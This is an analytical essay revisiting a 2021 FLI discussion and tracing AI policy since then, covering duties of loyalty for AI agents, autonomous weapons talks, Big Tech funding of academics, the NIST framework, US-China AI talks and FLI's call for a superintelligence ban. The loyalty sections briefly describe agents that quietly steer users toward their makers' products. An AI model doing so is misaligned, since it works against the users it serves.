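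The second request is weaker than the paper's proposal, since it relies on the kind of disclosure that Aguirre and his co-authors expected users to ignore. But it was easier to adopt, and the Oxford researchers asked for it too, citing the paper. The AI Act contains no general duty of loyalty. It bans some harmful forms of manipulation, but an assistant can quietly favor its maker's products and still fall well outside that ban.

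### Loyalty in the United States

*AI Loyalty by Design* (Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, 2021), a handbook chapter by the same four authors, extended the idea to systems that might stand in for doctors, lawyers and therapists, and argued that the law should require loyalty in some settings. Loyalty became a more urgent question once companies were selling agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as shopping with little supervision. In April 2025 lawyers, engineers and consumer advocates discussed loyal agents at a Stanford workshop. According to Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, they wanted independent audits and simulated purchases to test whether agents presented as loyal actually are.

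Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, made the fullest case for a legal duty. They placed it on the companies that develop and deploy agents, since software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. The companies would have to:

1. disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
2. keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners against the users' interests;
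3. use the data only for the user's task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
4. get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

They would start with health care and finance, where professionals already have such duties. Like the 2020 authors, they thought disclosure alone was inadequate, and they added a reason specific to agents: users never see the options the agent rejected. This also makes the duty hard to enforce in court, because a traveller who doesn't know about the cheaper hotel won't sue, and would have lost little anyway.

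Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has gone furthest towards legislation. A summary from his office (2026) describes agents acting "with a duty of loyalty to their user". His office's June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would give users of platforms with more than 50 million US customers the right to send an agent of their choice. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense or use the user's data for advertising. No contract or consent could waive these duties, which avoids the problem of users agreeing to terms they haven't read. The draft is stricter than the Stanford proposal, which would allow other uses of data with consent.

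Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 21 July 2026, and the U.S. Senate's record shows that it went to the Commerce Committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the bill does not say who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" may get a much more expensive one than expected, and it would be hard to tell whether the agent was disloyal or had misunderstood. Aguirre and his co-authors foresaw this difficulty in 2020, when they asked how a court could determine a user's best interest.

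Loyalty went from a research paper to a Senate bill in six years, but neither the EU nor the United States has yet made it a general legal duty for AI. It is also unclear how much the paper contributed. Genasci Smith and her co-authors do not cite it, and both works borrow from the much older law on agents and fiduciaries. Aguirre and his co-authors also built on an existing proposal to treat large technology companies as "information fiduciaries". They saw the problem early, but others could have reached the same answer without them.

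### Recommendation 3C and autonomous weapons

FLI co-championed Recommendation 3C, Javorsky's choice, and helped gather views from governments, companies, academics and civil society on how to put it into practice. The UN text contains the line Javorsky welcomed about delegating life and death decisions to machines, but with "should not" where Javorsky said "must not". A panel appointed by the Secretary-General published the recommendation with that line in June 2019, before FLI began its work as a champion, so FLI helped promote the line but could not have added it in that role. The recommendation, which does not bind any state, also calls for AI decisions that people can explain, humans who are accountable for them, and audits.

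States are discussing binding rules on autonomous weapons in separate talks in Geneva, under a treaty on conventional weapons. These talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. Support has grown elsewhere, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to three. Secretary-General António Guterres called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, but states had not agreed on one by the end of 2025.

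The Geneva group's mandate was to report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. The mandate covers only the elements of a possible agreement and leaves open whether that agreement would be binding. Even if the report succeeds, states would still have to negotiate a treaty, so they will almost certainly miss Guterres's deadline.

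## The lessons of 2020 and the priorities for 2021

When Perry asked what the year had taught them, six of the seven speakers gave much the same answer, that Covid-19 had shown how fragile societies are and how badly governments handle a large, unexpected threat. Tegmark said that before the pandemic it had been easy to dismiss people who worried about catastrophes and assume that governments would cope. Many governments then chose almost the worst strategy available, and bore enormous costs without preventing mass suffering.

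Aguirre said that researchers had developed vaccines and engineers had kept communications running, but that institutions full of capable people had made bad decisions. For example, skilled people built contact-tracing apps, but hardly anyone in the United States used them, because people didn't trust them. He also doubted that governments would have done much better against an equally contagious virus that killed 30% of the people it infected, instead of fewer than 1%.

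Several speakers hoped that people would now take larger risks seriously. Javorsky pointed out that advocates usually talk about near misses, such as nuclear false alarms, so audiences have to imagine what might have happened, whereas in 2020 people lived through a global disaster.

Tegmark gave a reason to doubt that this would last. He compared humanity to a person with early dementia, whose short-term memory is better than their long-term memory, and hoped people would remember Covid-19 for a decade or so. His example was South Korea, which had about 500 deaths in a population of over 50 million without a full lockdown. He credited the country's memory of SARS, but South Korea had very few SARS cases. It changed its planning after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a related disease that killed 38 people there. This supports his argument about memory, since MERS was more recent. But South Korea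 had learned from one coronavirus how to handle another, which is a much smaller step than learning from a pandemic to prepare for nuclear war or advanced AI.

### Big Tech's money

Tegmark's second lesson was that AI systems such as the language model GPT-3 were growing more powerful very fast, and that nobody had an effective plan for governing AI. He thought the harm had already begun, because algorithms built to keep people watching adverts did so by making them angry, and had split societies into hostile camps. He blamed society for failing to set rules and didn't think the companies were evil. But he said that Big Tech had more lobbyists in Washington and Brussels than any other industry and used money to silence its academic critics.

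For this last claim he recommended the best paper he had read that year, Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares the way technology companies fund universities with what the tobacco industry had done. The two brothers identified four purposes in the history of tobacco funding (looking responsible, influencing universities, steering researchers' questions and finding friendly academics) and looked for similar conduct by technology companies.

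They also searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for links to 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. In the table, "direct funding" means a grant or award to the professor. "Any link" also counts company funding during graduate or postdoctoral training and any past work for a company, even an internship.

| Group | Type of link | Professors with a link, out of those with known records | Share of known records | Share of whole group |
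|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 267 professors | Direct funding | 77 of 149 | 52% | 29% |
| All 267 professors | Any link | 125 of 148 | 84% | 47% |
| 135 working on AI | Direct funding | 48 of 83 | 58% | 36% |
| 135 working on AI | Any link | 75 of 85 | 88% | 56% |
| 49 with a paper on AI ethics | Direct funding | 19 of 33 | 58% | 39% |
| 49 with a paper on AI ethics | Any link | 32 of 33 | 97% | 65% |

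The 97% figure is probably too high. One internship was enough for a "yes", while a "no" required a fairly complete record, so leaving out the unknown cases raises the percentage. The true share could be anywhere from 65% to 98%. The direct funding figures are more informative. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have had company grants than AI professors in general, so there is no sign here that companies singled them out. Even so, few of the people at these universities who study AI's effects on society were clearly independent of the companies.

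The pattern continued outside the four universities. Ten of 17 commentaries on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a financial link. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, all but one of the ethics workshops from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked or had recently worked for Big Tech. The exception was a workshop on financial services, with the heads of AI at four banks.

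Tegmark's summary went further than the paper. Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that they could not prove any intention to influence academics, because the tobacco companies' motives came out only when lawsuits exposed internal documents. They argued that money biases research even if nobody intends it to. But they only counted professors' links to technology companies and did not test whether funded professors reached conclusions more favourable to those companies. Mohamed Abdalla had interned at Google and still wrote the paper. The brothers wanted every researcher to publish a full list of funders, and those who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent of the companies. The same worry applies to nonprofits such as FLI, whose grants could steer researchers towards the risks its donors care about.

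The same suspicion made Davey fear that much of the progress in AI safety was "false progress". He gave no examples of ethics-washing, but Abdalla and Abdalla described the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook and other companies founded in 2016 to work out good practice. The human rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 because it did not find that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. Davey still wanted allies inside the companies and people on ethics boards who would represent the safety community's concerns. He also wanted the press to cover how far Big Tech had infiltrated the boards.

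### Expected value

Brown took some encouragement from how well people had adapted in 2020, including his own family, who were working and studying under one roof over Zoom. This made him think that advocates should pay more attention to "consequence management", which means limiting the damage from a disaster when prevention fails.

Aguirre's priority for 2021 was to have more people understand expected value, the probability of an event multiplied by its impact, which helps in judging how much to spend on preparing for it. Institutions tend to plan for the most likely future. If a pandemic has a 10% chance of happening in a decade, the most likely decade has no pandemic, so a planner who thinks this way will never prepare for one. Over 50 years, though, the chance of at least one pandemic is 41%.

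Aguirre said that if such a pandemic would cost tens of trillions of dollars, it makes sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions to avoid it. Suppose the cost is $20 trillion. The expected loss is then 10% of that, or $2 trillion. This doesn't mean that any programme cheaper than $2 trillion is worth buying, because most programmes remove only part of the risk. A $100 billion programme can pay for itself in two ways:

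- It prevents pandemics, and cuts the chance by more than half a percentage point, from 10% to below 9.5%. Half a percent of $20 trillion is $100 billion.
- It leaves the chance at 10% but cuts the damage by more than $1 trillion, or 5%. This is Brown's consequence management.

Both targets look easy to reach, and counting the deaths would make them even easier. However, nobody can observe a fall from 10% to 9.5%, so a government would have to trust an estimate. Pandemics happen often enough to estimate their probability roughly from past cases, but human extinction has no precedent, and the loss would be so large that even an invented probability can seem to justify almost any expense.

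### The argument over deterrence

Nicholson thought this kind of reasoning was part of the problem, because a detached, technical way of thinking had taken hold in the 20th century and now limits even the solutions people can imagine. (The philosopher Martin Heidegger, whom Nicholson didn't mention, made a similar argument.) Nicholson gave the example of people worried about social media addiction, who are advised to turn off notifications or install an app that tracks their use of other apps, and never ask how the technology came to shape their lives.

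According to Nicholson, campaigners for nuclear disarmament make the same mistake when they cite existential risk, the cost of the arsenals or the effects of a war on health and the economy. These concerns are valid, but they will not persuade somebody who believes in deterrence, the idea that nuclear weapons keep the peace because nobody dares to start a war. Perry and Aguirre had far more faith in such arguments. Perry wanted governments to have a basic understanding of the types of existential risk, their probabilities and the possible remedies.

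Nicholson is right about deterrence. Its supporters already agree that nuclear war would be terrible, since the threat wouldn't work otherwise. They can do Aguirre's calculation and conclude that disarmament would increase the expected loss by making a conventional war between great powers more likely. The two sides disagree about probabilities that nobody can measure, so understanding expected value better won't settle the dispute.

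But many decisions don't depend on this disagreement. Supporters and opponents of deterrence would both lose if a false alarm started a war, so both have a reason to pay for better warning systems. The disagreement doesn't extend to pandemics, since nobody thinks they help prevent war. Perry and Aguirre's approach should work for risks like these, where the obstacle is neglect.

Nicholson proposed instead asking how people came to live alongside such weapons, then rethinking values and telling "better stories about the future". Nicholson didn't explain how this would get a government to give up any warheads, and it is hard to see how it would. The Future of Life Award, which Nicholson ran, is perhaps the closest FLI came to such storytelling.

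### What each speaker wanted

| Speaker | Priority for 2021 |
|---|---|
| Tegmark | Stop the decline: hold Big Tech to account and repair relations between the United States and China |
| Aguirre | Decisions based on expected value; a trustworthy source of public information |
| Nicholson | A rethinking of people's relationship with technology |
| Javorsky | A return to multilateralism, with dialogue between countries and between disciplines |
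| Brown | Engagement with governments, especially on the NIST framework |
| Davey | No answer to this question; earlier he had asked for realism about ethics-washing and a louder, more united community |
| Perry | Governments that understand existential risk, institutions dedicated to it, and more global cooperation |

### The NIST framework

Brown's request was the most specific and is the easiest to follow. The National AI Initiative Act, which FLI had supported, directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, to write a framework for managing AI risks. Congress passed the Act as part of the yearly defence bill, over a presidential veto, on 1 January 2021, according to *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, an article from the law firm Wiley. The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and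 Trade* gave NIST two years and authorised about $391 million over five years for its work on AI standards, although Congress still had to provide the money. Brown said the framework would be "required by law", but the law required only that NIST write it, and companies could ignore it.

FLI took part, as Brown had promised. In comments to NIST, Brown (2021) asked the agency to include catastrophic and existential risks in the framework, along with small effects that add up, such as a recommendation system that radicalises 0.1% of its users. He argued that a risk assessment must not depend on knowing what an AI system is for, because general systems have too many possible uses. He proposed two further tests of a system's trustworthiness: how general it is, and how loyal it is to its user, in the sense of Aguirre's paper. FLI raised catastrophic risk, loyalty and general-purpose systems again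 when NIST published a first draft.

NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks after the two years ran out. It groups the work of managing risk under four headings:

1. Govern: decide who is responsible and build the right habits across the organisation.
2. Map: establish the setting in which a system will operate and what could go wrong.
3. Measure: test and track those risks.
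4. Manage: decide which risks matter most and act on them.

FLI got part of what it asked for. The summary in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) states that AI risks can be long-term, low-probability, systemic and high-impact, the same four features Brown had listed in 2021. However, these terms are common in risk management, and the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Submission to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* also asked for more emphasis on unlikely but catastrophic risks. NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI does not include generality or loyalty.

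In its *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023), the Future of Life Institute welcomed the framework but argued that its main weakness was that companies would need incentives to use it. It suggested that AI conferences could require compliance, insurers could offer compliant companies better cover, and governments could favour them as suppliers.

The framework has survived a change of government, but with changes. NIST added guidance on generative AI in July 2024 and published a plan for similar guidance on critical infrastructure in April 2026. Version 1.0 is now under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but did not list catastrophic risk. The framework also has a new label, as it appears on NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*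 (2017), which the agency last changed in September 2026. That month President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

### The United States and China

Tegmark hoped that relations between the United States and China would stop getting worse in 2021 and gradually improve. He argued that with powerful technology "we either win together or we all lose together". When people objected that the two countries' goals were too different, he pointed out that both had adopted the UN's development goals. But a country that wants to end poverty can also want better weapons than its rival. Relations did not recover in 2021, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

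Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI three times in 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they talked about guardrails but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

In September, Xi came to Washington and urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The visit coincided with what Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called the countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. This time, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

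The third meeting was in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan once. The incident channel is the more useful of the two agreements, because officials can use it without first settling what human control means. This is a modest start on what Tegmark asked for, and it comes five years late.

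### Institutions, information and lobbying

Perry wanted institutions devoted solely to existential risks. Governments have mostly set up narrower ones. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required an assessment of the major threats but created no permanent agency. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the best-known university centres in the field, in 2024.

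Aguirre wanted better public information because he thought there was almost no connection between how widely a story spreads and whether it is true. He blamed this on distribution systems that reward outrage and advertising revenue. He was working on two remedies, Metaculus and Improve the News. Metaculus checks its users' combined forecasts against events, so a reader can see how often it has been right. Its AI tournament, with $50,000 in prizes, was meant to produce enough forecasts to train models to combine them better. Improve the News, a project of Tegmark's that later became Verity, helps readers compare how different outlets cover a story.

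Metaculus deserves more trust, but only on questions that future events will resolve, which excludes much of what people argue about in the news. Aguirre would have settled for a system that only a small fraction of people used at first. Both projects provide that, but neither has changed how most people get their news.

Big Tech's influence on AI rules is harder to follow because influence, unlike access, is usually not visible. Stan reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple were expected at the September state dinner for Xi, after the same group had met in Beijing in May. Even access to two presidents did not get Nvidia what it wanted, since the AI chips that the United States had licensed for sale to China were still not being sold there. The EU's delay to its rules on high-risk AI gave companies more time, but that alone doesn't show that lobbying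 caused the delay. Tegmark wanted governments rather than lobbyists to decide, but he didn't say how to tell whether they had.

### From advice to prohibition

FLI's approach changed more than anyone in the episode predicted. In its 2020 open letter, FLI had only encouraged the European Commission to regulate AI with foresight. On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI called on all AI labs to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter received 31,810 signatures, but no leading lab paused.

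FLI's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* goes further than its pause letter and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The statement uses the term to mean AI that surpasses human abilities, not AI in general, as the US government now does. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement had 134,015 signatures by early 2026, more than four times as many as the pause letter. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how much public support would be enough.

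The new approach has roots in the 2021 episode. Davey complained that the community worried too much about spreading the wrong ideas and should make its voice louder. Perry wanted the wider public to understand the risks, and the 2025 statement gives the public a say in whether the ban ends. The 2021 gift allowed FLI to campaign on a larger scale, but open letters cost little, and the speed of AI progress was probably the more important cause of the change.

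FLI continued the quieter policy work that Brown liked best alongside its campaign for a ban. In May 2026 it finished an 18-month project with the Federation of American Scientists (2026) on how AI affects global risk, including biosecurity. The policy work and the campaign can conflict, because a company or official who wants help managing the risks of advanced AI may not want it from an organisation trying to stop its development.
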